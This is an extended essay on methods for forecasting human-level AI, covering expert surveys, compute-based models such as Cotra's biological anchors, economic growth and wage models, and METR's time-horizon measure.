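From 2012 Hanson asked experts he met how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield of AI had covered in the past 20 years. He wanted people who had worked in a field for that long, and about 15 answered. His own guess, for the work on probability that he knew best, was 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. If progress continues at the same speed, the rest of the calculation is simple:

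years to go = years observed ÷ fraction covered − years observed

If a field covers 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years at that rate, and 180 remain. If it covers 5 per cent, the whole distance takes 400 years, and 380 remain. The table applies the formula to some of the answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years to go |
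|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 1% | 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

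Hanson thought a broadly capable machine would take even longer to develop than human-level ability in a typical subfield of AI, because it would probably need that ability in most subfields. In 2015 he used the estimate to argue against Martin Ford's warning that machines would soon leave most adults without work. But a machine can displace workers long before it reaches human level in most subfields. A translator's job, for example, depends mainly on language.

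The assumption of constant speed matters even more. Suppose a field covered 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, but went twice as far in the second decade as in the first. If its speed kept doubling each decade, it would cover 13, 27 and 53 per cent of the distance in the next three decades, and reach human level in about 30 years instead of 180. Of the nine people who told Hanson whether their field's speed had changed, four said it was accelerating, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing.

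A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a similar question, but accepted people with careers of any length. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the results. The answers Hanson collected imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while the 2016 answers imply 36. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field imply a wait of 24 years, compared with 142 for the eight with at least 20 years. If progress in a field is speeding up, people with longer careers include more of the slow early years in their average, so extrapolating at a constant rate gives a later date. By 2023 the same calculation gave a median of 19 years.

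Hanson's estimate has proved wrong for language. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied human-level ability in about 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate that the field had come 10 per cent of the way implied the 2190s. Within about ten years, language models could converse, translate and write essays as well as most people. Aaron Dollar said in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1 per cent of the way to human level, though progress was accelerating. Robots are still well short of human level, but the results of Figure's home trials are hard to reconcile with the 2,000-year wait that Dollar's estimate implied.

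AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* gives another reason why the method could overestimate the time until human-level AI. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce it without contributions from the rest. Something like this happened with language models, which also learned to program and do mathematics. An average over the subfields of 2012 did not indicate that one method would spread to so many of them.

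### Asking for a date

Surveys that ask for a date go back at least to the early 1970s, when most of the researchers Donald Michie surveyed expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. That was much better than Herbert Simon's forecast for 1980. Later surveys often relied on whoever was easy to reach, and MIRI warned in 2013 that most of them had strong sampling bias. Respondents to a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, according to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

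Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues avoided much of this problem by writing to everyone they could find who had recently published at leading venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the next two.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
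|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when she defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Low response rates would matter most if people worried about AI were more likely to reply. To reduce this risk, the invitations described the subject only vaguely, and in 2023 each respondent received $50. Fewer than 8 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match human labour, so enthusiasts probably did not determine the result.

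In the question about tasks, the researchers asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the answers estimate when machines will have this capability at a lower cost than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average probability reached 50 per cent.

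Small differences in the question greatly changed the forecast date for machines doing every task. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the other half gave the probability for fixed years. In 2023 the first group gave a 50 per cent chance within 17 years (roughly 2040), and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years (roughly 2057). The researchers knew of no evidence that either format was more accurate, so they gave them equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

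The definition of human-level AI made surprisingly little difference to the forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 survey that asked when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. Although this is a much easier goal than doing every task, the respondents gave even odds of reaching it by 2060, almost exactly the date that other researchers gave for every task. This suggests that many respondents were forecasting human-level AI in general rather than applying the survey's definition.

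The forecast date by which machines could do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Such a large shift in so short a time suggests that respondents were not simply extending a steady trend. When asked which change would have most slowed AI progress over the past decade, they chose a smaller fall in the cost of computing, though they also rated data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort as important.

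### Every task and every occupation

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. The forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations should therefore be almost the same, but in the surveys they were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the survey answers before any curve-fitting. The median respondent asked about tasks saw a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations saw only a 10 per cent chance that they could do every occupation within 50. Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions to different people at random, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this gap, and it must come from the questions.

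In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several reasons why forecasts for tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions. The question about occupations also followed questions about four particular jobs and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

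That request may have pushed the date back. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. Someone who expects mathematicians to keep working long after lorry drivers have been replaced will probably choose a distant year for when all jobs can be automated. In 2016 researchers also expected the automation of their own job, AI research, to take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, while they expected lorry driving to take 10 to 13. AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research.

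Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same question and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing the more convenient date, but the result is an average that few respondents share. When asked about every occupation, many thought full automation by 2100 almost certain, and many others thought it almost impossible.

### Milestones reached by 2026

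The surveys also asked when AI could do particular tasks and jobs, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build a suitable system and finish it in less than a year. The table shows the years by which respondents saw at least an even chance.

| Task or job | Survey | Date | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
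| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by then |
| Write a high-school essay worth a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Reached about three years early |
| Drive a lorry | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless on some routes only |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Reached early |
| Adapt an open language model to a new purpose | 2023 | 2028 | Reached early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2023 | 2033 | Not reached |
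| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not reached |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Reached 24 years early |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of approximate computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes that release in *The Mathocalypse*. Respondents forecast 2045 for a related milestone, routinely proving theorems worthy of a top journal. This milestone is harder to score because the machine must also decide which theorems to prove.

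A forecast of an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of an earlier success, so one early success would not show that the probabilities were bad. But the respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel within ten years, more than a decade before it could prove publishable theorems. Moravec, who expected theorem proving to come before hand-eye coordination, was more accurate.

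Respondents also sometimes misjudged AI's existing abilities. The 2023 survey kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could already do. One task was to write short, readable Python code for a simple sorting method. GPT-4 could do this when OpenAI released it in March 2023, yet respondents that October collectively placed it in the future. The question's wording is partly responsible, because it asks how many years remain and does not invite respondents to say that AI can already do the task.

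### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that people had volunteered, rather than given in answer to a survey, from the 1950s onwards. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and Simon's prediction of twenty years is in the middle of that range.

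The clustering is suspicious because the interval stays the same while the starting date moves. If people in 1960, 1985 and 2010 all say "twenty years", they are predicting 1980, 2005 and 2030, so they cannot all be extrapolating the same trend. About twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience and long enough to allow for unknown discoveries. The Grace surveys do not show this pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait for machines to do every task fell from 45 years to 38, while the predicted date stayed nearly constant, as it should if forecasters have learned nothing new.

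Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and many writers repeated the finding. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace traced it to an error in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The correction means that this dataset gave no grounds for calling the two groups' predictions indistinguishable, but it does not show that experts predict well. In his own survey, Walsh had people classify the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled. Experts in AI and robotics thought fewer of them were at risk than non-experts did.

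Another of their comparisons, between current predictions and past failures, is weaker than it sounds. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date had failed, and any accurate prediction had to give a later one. The failures were therefore the shorter-range predictions from earlier decades. They show that many people were too optimistic, but a current prediction can resemble them and still be right. A 2012 forecast that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away puts its arrival between 2027 and 2037.

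The collection is also a poor sample of opinion, because people who expect AI in 20 years have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in 200 or who think nobody can know. Grace's surveys include some of the people who are less likely to publish, which may be one reason the surveys give later dates.

### Accuracy by method and time span

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. A long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues graded several hundred technology forecasts and found that quantitative methods such as trend analysis were more accurate than judgement, and that short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

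The accuracy of a forecast also depends on its subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts judge the list in 2002, and they found that fewer than half had arrived on time. For computers and communications the figure was about 80 per cent, which Albright attributed to the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying parts. That result supports extending trends in computing, but the successful forecasts were for particular products and services. Forecasting machines that can do all human work requires a much bigger assumption about what those trends will make possible.

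Formal methods have not produced agreement on when to expect human-level AI. Grace and colleagues list the median dates from several explicit models, which run from 2052 to beyond 3000, depending on whether the model starts from computing power, brain simulation or the rate of new insights. Forecasts that rest on judgement are closer together, mostly between 2031 and 2060, but they shift quickly. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

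Forecasts for the next year or so can soon be checked against results. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* discusses FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Among survey respondents who made their forecasts before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median prediction for the end of 2025 was lower than the 24 per cent o3 had scored by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on that survey as people who expected it later. Accuracy on short-term questions therefore gives little help in choosing between their long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel, begun in 2025, that repeatedly answers both short-term and long-term questions, which should eventually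 provide a better test.

### How economists have used the dates

Economists who need a date for human-level AI can cite a survey of thousands of researchers instead of defending their own guess. The 2023 survey gives two dates for full automation, one for every task and a later one for every occupation. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Two of the six were economics papers, one on the risks of advanced AI and one on using real interest rates to infer whether investors expect it.

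One survey forecast that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until 2116, and the choice between these dates can decide the answer to a question about interest rates. A 30-year bond issued in 2024 matures in 2054. The 2047 date falls within the life of the bond, so investors who believe it should already be demanding a higher return. If the change comes in 2116, 62 years after the bond has been repaid, today's interest rate provides almost no information about it.

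Adamczewski recommends giving a range, and suggests a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Even this range leaves out much of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent for 2048. An economist could run a model with both ends of that range, and if a policy worked only at one end, the survey would not be enough to justify it.

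## Computing-power forecasts in economic models

Some economists have put the trend in computing power into their models instead of taking a date from a survey. William Nordhaus of Yale estimated the cost of computing back to 1850, partly from data that Hans Moravec had collected. He then asked whether computers were about to cause runaway economic growth. Later models use computing power to estimate when all work will be automated and what would happen to wages.

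### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. That rate would reduce the cost by a factor of 10²⁴ over the period, but his chart of these costs spans a factor of only 10¹⁶. He probably means that computing power per dollar grew by 53 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 20 months. He estimated that the brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected the fastest supercomputer to reach that speed by 2017. His own growth rate of 82 per cent a year gives 2020, and a supercomputer first officially passed that speed in 2022.

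Cheap computing need not make the whole economy grow quickly, because people cannot eat software, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms increase their use of computers relative to labour when computers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If it is below 1, computers take a shrinking share of spending as they get cheaper, and their progress eventually stops mattering. If it is above 1, their share keeps rising, and growth accelerates:

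growth of output = s × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

Here *s* is capital's share of income. Suppose the number of workers is constant and capital, which now consists mostly of computers, improves by 10 per cent a year. If *s* is 40 per cent and the amount of capital grows by 3 per cent, output grows by 5.2 per cent. If *s* reaches 80 per cent and the richer economy adds 15 per cent to its capital each year, output grows by 20 per cent. Robin Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

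Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although almost all income went to the owners of capital. He noted that Herbert Simon had expected computers to do anything a person can do, but had not expected them to accelerate productivity greatly, and he thought the two beliefs hard to reconcile.

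He then looked for six signs of approaching runaway growth in American data.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: it was close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | Failed: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the peak in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income for capital | Passed |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio fell slowly |
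| Information technology a rising share of all capital | Passed |
| Hidden gains from computers raising productivity in other industries | Failed |

Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate dates. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and in his simulation growth passed 20 per cent a year when the share passed 80 per cent. At that rate, the share would take 85 years to rise from about 40 per cent to 80 per cent, so he gave a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years, though his summary table gives 100 years or more. At the rate since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, the same rise would take 200 years. Using the share of information technology in all capital, he estimated a date more than a century away.

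These dates depend on a link between computers and capital's share of income that Nordhaus did not establish. He acknowledged that some of the increase might come from housing or measurement errors. Paul Krugman's explanation, monopoly power, would also raise the share without any automation. The tests also measure effects on the economy, so a machine that could do most jobs but was not yet widely used would have almost no effect on the results.

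In 2026 a Stanford Digital Economy Lab group led by Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of *Race Against the Machine*, updated the exercise in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It kept three of the six tests and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026 the lab found strong evidence of transformation in two of its 12 indicators, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence". The two strong results were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continued old upward trends, which the lab counts as evidence because it compares recent values with 2010 levels.

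The lab rated productivity growth neutral, although Brynjolfsson had been more optimistic in February. He told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and that the country was starting to benefit from its investment in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this increase with the one after the 2009 crisis, when output per hour rose because employers cut hours faster than output fell. In the late-1990s boom, by contrast, output grew by about 5 per cent a year. One good year is not enough to settle the question, and Brynjolfsson himself said that several more periods of growth were needed.

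### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to extending the trend in computing power. She asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec's retina calculation had covered only the computing needed to run a mind.

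Her central estimate for a working brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that an AI system would need ten times as many, because its design would be less efficient, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In simplified form, her formula for training is:

operations to train = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the seconds per example the horizon, meaning the time it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a system that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. With a horizon of 30 seconds and roughly one example for each parameter, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³² operations. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years.

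She also used three cruder comparisons with biology, and weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it. The table follows Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
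| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much computing. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, and that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Combining these trends with the anchors gave a probability of about 8 per cent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

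### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later measurements. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she underestimated progress in algorithms, assuming that efficiency would improve by 30 per cent a year when it improved by about 200 per cent. Effective computing, meaning the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, and her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply about 2.5-fold.

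A simplified calculation shows how much each error matters. It starts with the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, and ignores Cotra's limits on spending and hardware. Each column uses one of her estimates for neural networks.

| Yearly growth in effective computing | 10³² operations | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold: Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2043 | 2049 | 2056 |
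| 5.6-fold: with algorithms improving threefold | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 10.7-fold: with all the measured rates | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |

In the middle column, correcting the algorithms brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting everything else by four. The choice of anchor matters less. The threshold rises 100,000-fold from the first column to the last, but this adds only five years at the fastest growth rate.

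Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of programs that recognise pictures. The study found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the general abilities of a transformative system. But matching an old program was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and progress at the frontier was much faster. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

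The blogger Nostalgebraist argued, in effect, that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and pointed out how little research supported the one for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra treated the rates of progress as fixed, so her probabilities understated the uncertainty. Both were right. Allowing for a wide range of rates would have put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 well above 8 per cent.

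Nobody can check the median forecast of 2052 yet. As of December 2026, AI has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the corrected date of about 2030 could also prove wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now give central dates in the 2030s, and recommend that independent researchers test such models against outcomes, as they do in climate science.

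Cotra also expected short-horizon networks to be able to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of the economically valuable work people did. Her examples included customer service, routine programming, research assistance and repetitive factory work that needs dexterity. By 2026 AI could do much of the screen-based work, but factory work remained difficult for it.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

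Several researchers have tried to measure this input because it changes the forecast date so much. They usually estimate how much less computing power a developer needs each year to build an equally capable system.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.3-fold |
| Ho and others, 2024, for 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold |
| MIRI, 2025, for 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

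Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, used a statistical method to put models and tests on one scale. If a strong model has taken both an easy test and a hard one, its results show how the two tests compare, so researchers can rank models that never took the same test. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models that reached a given ability with less computing than any before them. Critics replied that this estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computing for their ability. When a later model matches one of these with much less computing, the gain looks enormous. The objection is sound for forecasts of the most advanced models, though the higher figures may describe how fast other companies can catch up.

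A single number may not be enough to describe progress in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, saves more computing the larger the model is. An improvement might therefore save little computing in a small experiment and a great deal in the largest systems.

The uncertainty about algorithms weakens the main advantage of computing power as a trend variable. Moravec could look up a computer's speed and price in a catalogue, but researchers cannot observe effective computing directly and infer it partly from what models can do. Effective computing describes progress better than a count of operations, but it is no longer an independent measure for predicting ability.

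### Korinek and Suh's ranked tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how growth in computing power would affect wages. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground ranks much higher. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a frontier, which moves up the ranking at an exponential rate, as in Moore's law.

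The outcome depends mainly on whether the ranking of tasks has a maximum. The brain's limited computing power may set one, in which case the frontier eventually passes it and machines can then do every task. Otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

The example below uses Korinek and Suh's equations with invented numbers. The economy has one unit of labour and *K* units of capital, *f* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task cannot easily make up for a lack of another. While people are scarce compared with machines:

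output = 1 ÷ (f²/K + (1 − f)²)

wage = (output × (1 − f))²

In both cases, machines can do half of the tasks at the start, and capital starts at 4 units and grows by 50 per cent each period. Machines then take over another 10 per cent of all tasks each period in the bounded case, and a fifth of the remaining tasks in the unbounded case.

| Period | Bounded: tasks automated | Wage | Unbounded: tasks automated | Wage |
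|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 3.3 | 60% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 70% | 4.3 | 68% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 5.2 | 74% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 4.0 | 80% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.0 | 84% | 10.8 |

While some tasks still need people, adding machines makes human work scarcer and more valuable. Once machines can do every task, the formulas no longer apply. A worker then adds only as much as one more unit of capital, and the wage falls to 1. Output is higher in the bounded case, about 31 compared with 20, but nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital. Wages also start to fall before automation is complete, because people crowd into the few tasks left. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks even harder to substitute, wages fall by about 85 per cent after machines can do 83 per cent of tasks.

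The two wage columns are the same to one decimal place for the first three periods. Rising wages in the 2020s fit both cases, so they are weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

Korinek and Suh took their dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They ran one scenario with full automation after 20 years (2043) and another after five (2028). Their model's exponential shape is based on computing power, but the dates are based on one expert's judgement. The simulations show what would follow if Hinton was right, but they don't test his forecast.

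They also found that slowing automation could help workers a great deal but would reduce output. If the government in the bounded example stopped automation at 80 per cent and capital kept growing at the same rate, the wage in period 5 would be 10.7 instead of 1, but output would be 16 instead of 31. Reserving some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, could have a similar effect. In practice, savers might invest less if they expected lower returns, which would reduce both the wage and output.

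Korinek and Suh forecast a collapse in wages using much the same computing trend that Nordhaus used in his simulation, where wages rise sharply. Nordhaus assumed that computers never replace people perfectly, so each person becomes more valuable as computers multiply. In their bounded case, Korinek and Suh assume that computers eventually replace people perfectly. Economists cannot tell from data on computing costs which assumption is correct.

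### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier of automation advances at the same speed however much people spend on computers. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in 2025, makes that speed depend on investment. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates the pace of AI progress instead of taking it as given.

GATE has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective computing power, and the second converts that power into the share of tasks that AI can do. The third calculates how much the economy produces with its people, machines and AI, and how much of that output people save. Some of the savings pay for more chips and research, so automation speeds up further automation. This feedback does not cause runaway growth immediately, because building quickly costs extra and research gets harder as researchers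 use up the easier ideas. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and see how growth and wages respond.

GATE still needs a threshold for full automation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it sets this threshold in the same way as the biological anchors. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy did the same, but also let AI speed up research. Davidson's central date was about ten years earlier than Cotra's, and it moved to 2030 when another researcher, John Crox, put in later measurements. About half of the move to 2030 came from Crox's assumption that the AI of 2024 could already do a small share of AI research, which is much harder to check than the price of chips. Because these models take their threshold from Cotra's work, they do not independently confirm it.

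Investors in GATE also know that automation will multiply output, so they give up a great deal of consumption to build computers now. Real companies do not know whether or when that will happen, and they would lose much of the gain to competitors and customers. GATE is therefore better for comparing assumptions, such as a high or low cost of building quickly, than for predicting when automation will happen.

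### Bottlenecks, spending limits and physical work

Many economists doubt that automating most tasks would make an economy grow explosively, because the remaining tasks would limit growth. Suppose a product needs 100 hours of work in fixed proportions, and machines can do 80 of those hours at no cost. If everyone moves to the remaining 20 hours, output can rise fivefold at most. Automating 90 per cent of the work allows a tenfold rise, and 99 per cent a hundredfold rise, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. In a similar example from Nordhaus, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none.

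Some evidence supports such bottlenecks. In American data from 1929 to 2012, Nordhaus found that people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find a pattern that fits "weak links", tasks that limit output however cheap AI becomes elsewhere. They also argue that firms must redesign jobs and procedures before they benefit from AI, and that most have not yet invested enough in doing so.

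People who expect rapid growth can reply that a bottleneck also becomes the most profitable task to automate. Bottlenecks are therefore of little use in predicting when machines will be able to do all work, but they do affect what happens before then. In Korinek and Suh's unbounded case, wages keep rising because some bottlenecks remain.

A different objection is that spending on computers cannot keep growing much faster than the economy. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and its cost grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $300 billion, about 1 per cent of American GDP, in just over six years. After that, growth in effective computing would have to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years and algorithms improved threefold a year, effective computing would still grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, covering the remaining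 distance to the threshold would take about 1.7 times as long as at 10.7-fold growth.

A limit on spending could slow progress in algorithms too, because researchers need computers to test new ideas. Materials and energy could also become scarce. Korinek and Suh found that if a fixed resource holds back production, the economy can stagnate and wages can collapse at the same time.

Physical work is the biggest problem for these models. Korinek and Suh rank even physical tasks mainly by the computing they require, but Moravec's household robots did not arrive when he predicted, which shows that fast enough computers are not sufficient. A model that ranks tasks by computing alone will therefore tend to predict that plumbing and cleaning will be automated sooner than they are.

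One of Korinek and Suh's scenarios partly allows for this. AI rapidly automates a large group of tasks, such as office work, while many others remain hard to automate. Wages collapse at first, because too many people compete for the remaining work, and recover once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again. This scenario fits December 2026 better than the others do, since AI has advanced much further in office work than in physical work. But it probably makes the adjustment look too easy, because the main version of the model treats all workers as identical, so a displaced accountant can start work as an electrician the same day.

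## Forecasts from the length and kind of tasks AI can complete

Since 2025 many forecasters have extrapolated trends in the work AI systems can do, rather than in the computers that run them. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. These forecasts assume that results on test tasks carry over to jobs. In 2026 AI companies published data from their own offices that can be used to check this assumption.

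### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

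The tasks have to cover a huge range of difficulty. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, could write a complex program in one go. No single existing test suited both. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a second to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

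The AI system then attempts every task six times. METR checks the successes for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log T))

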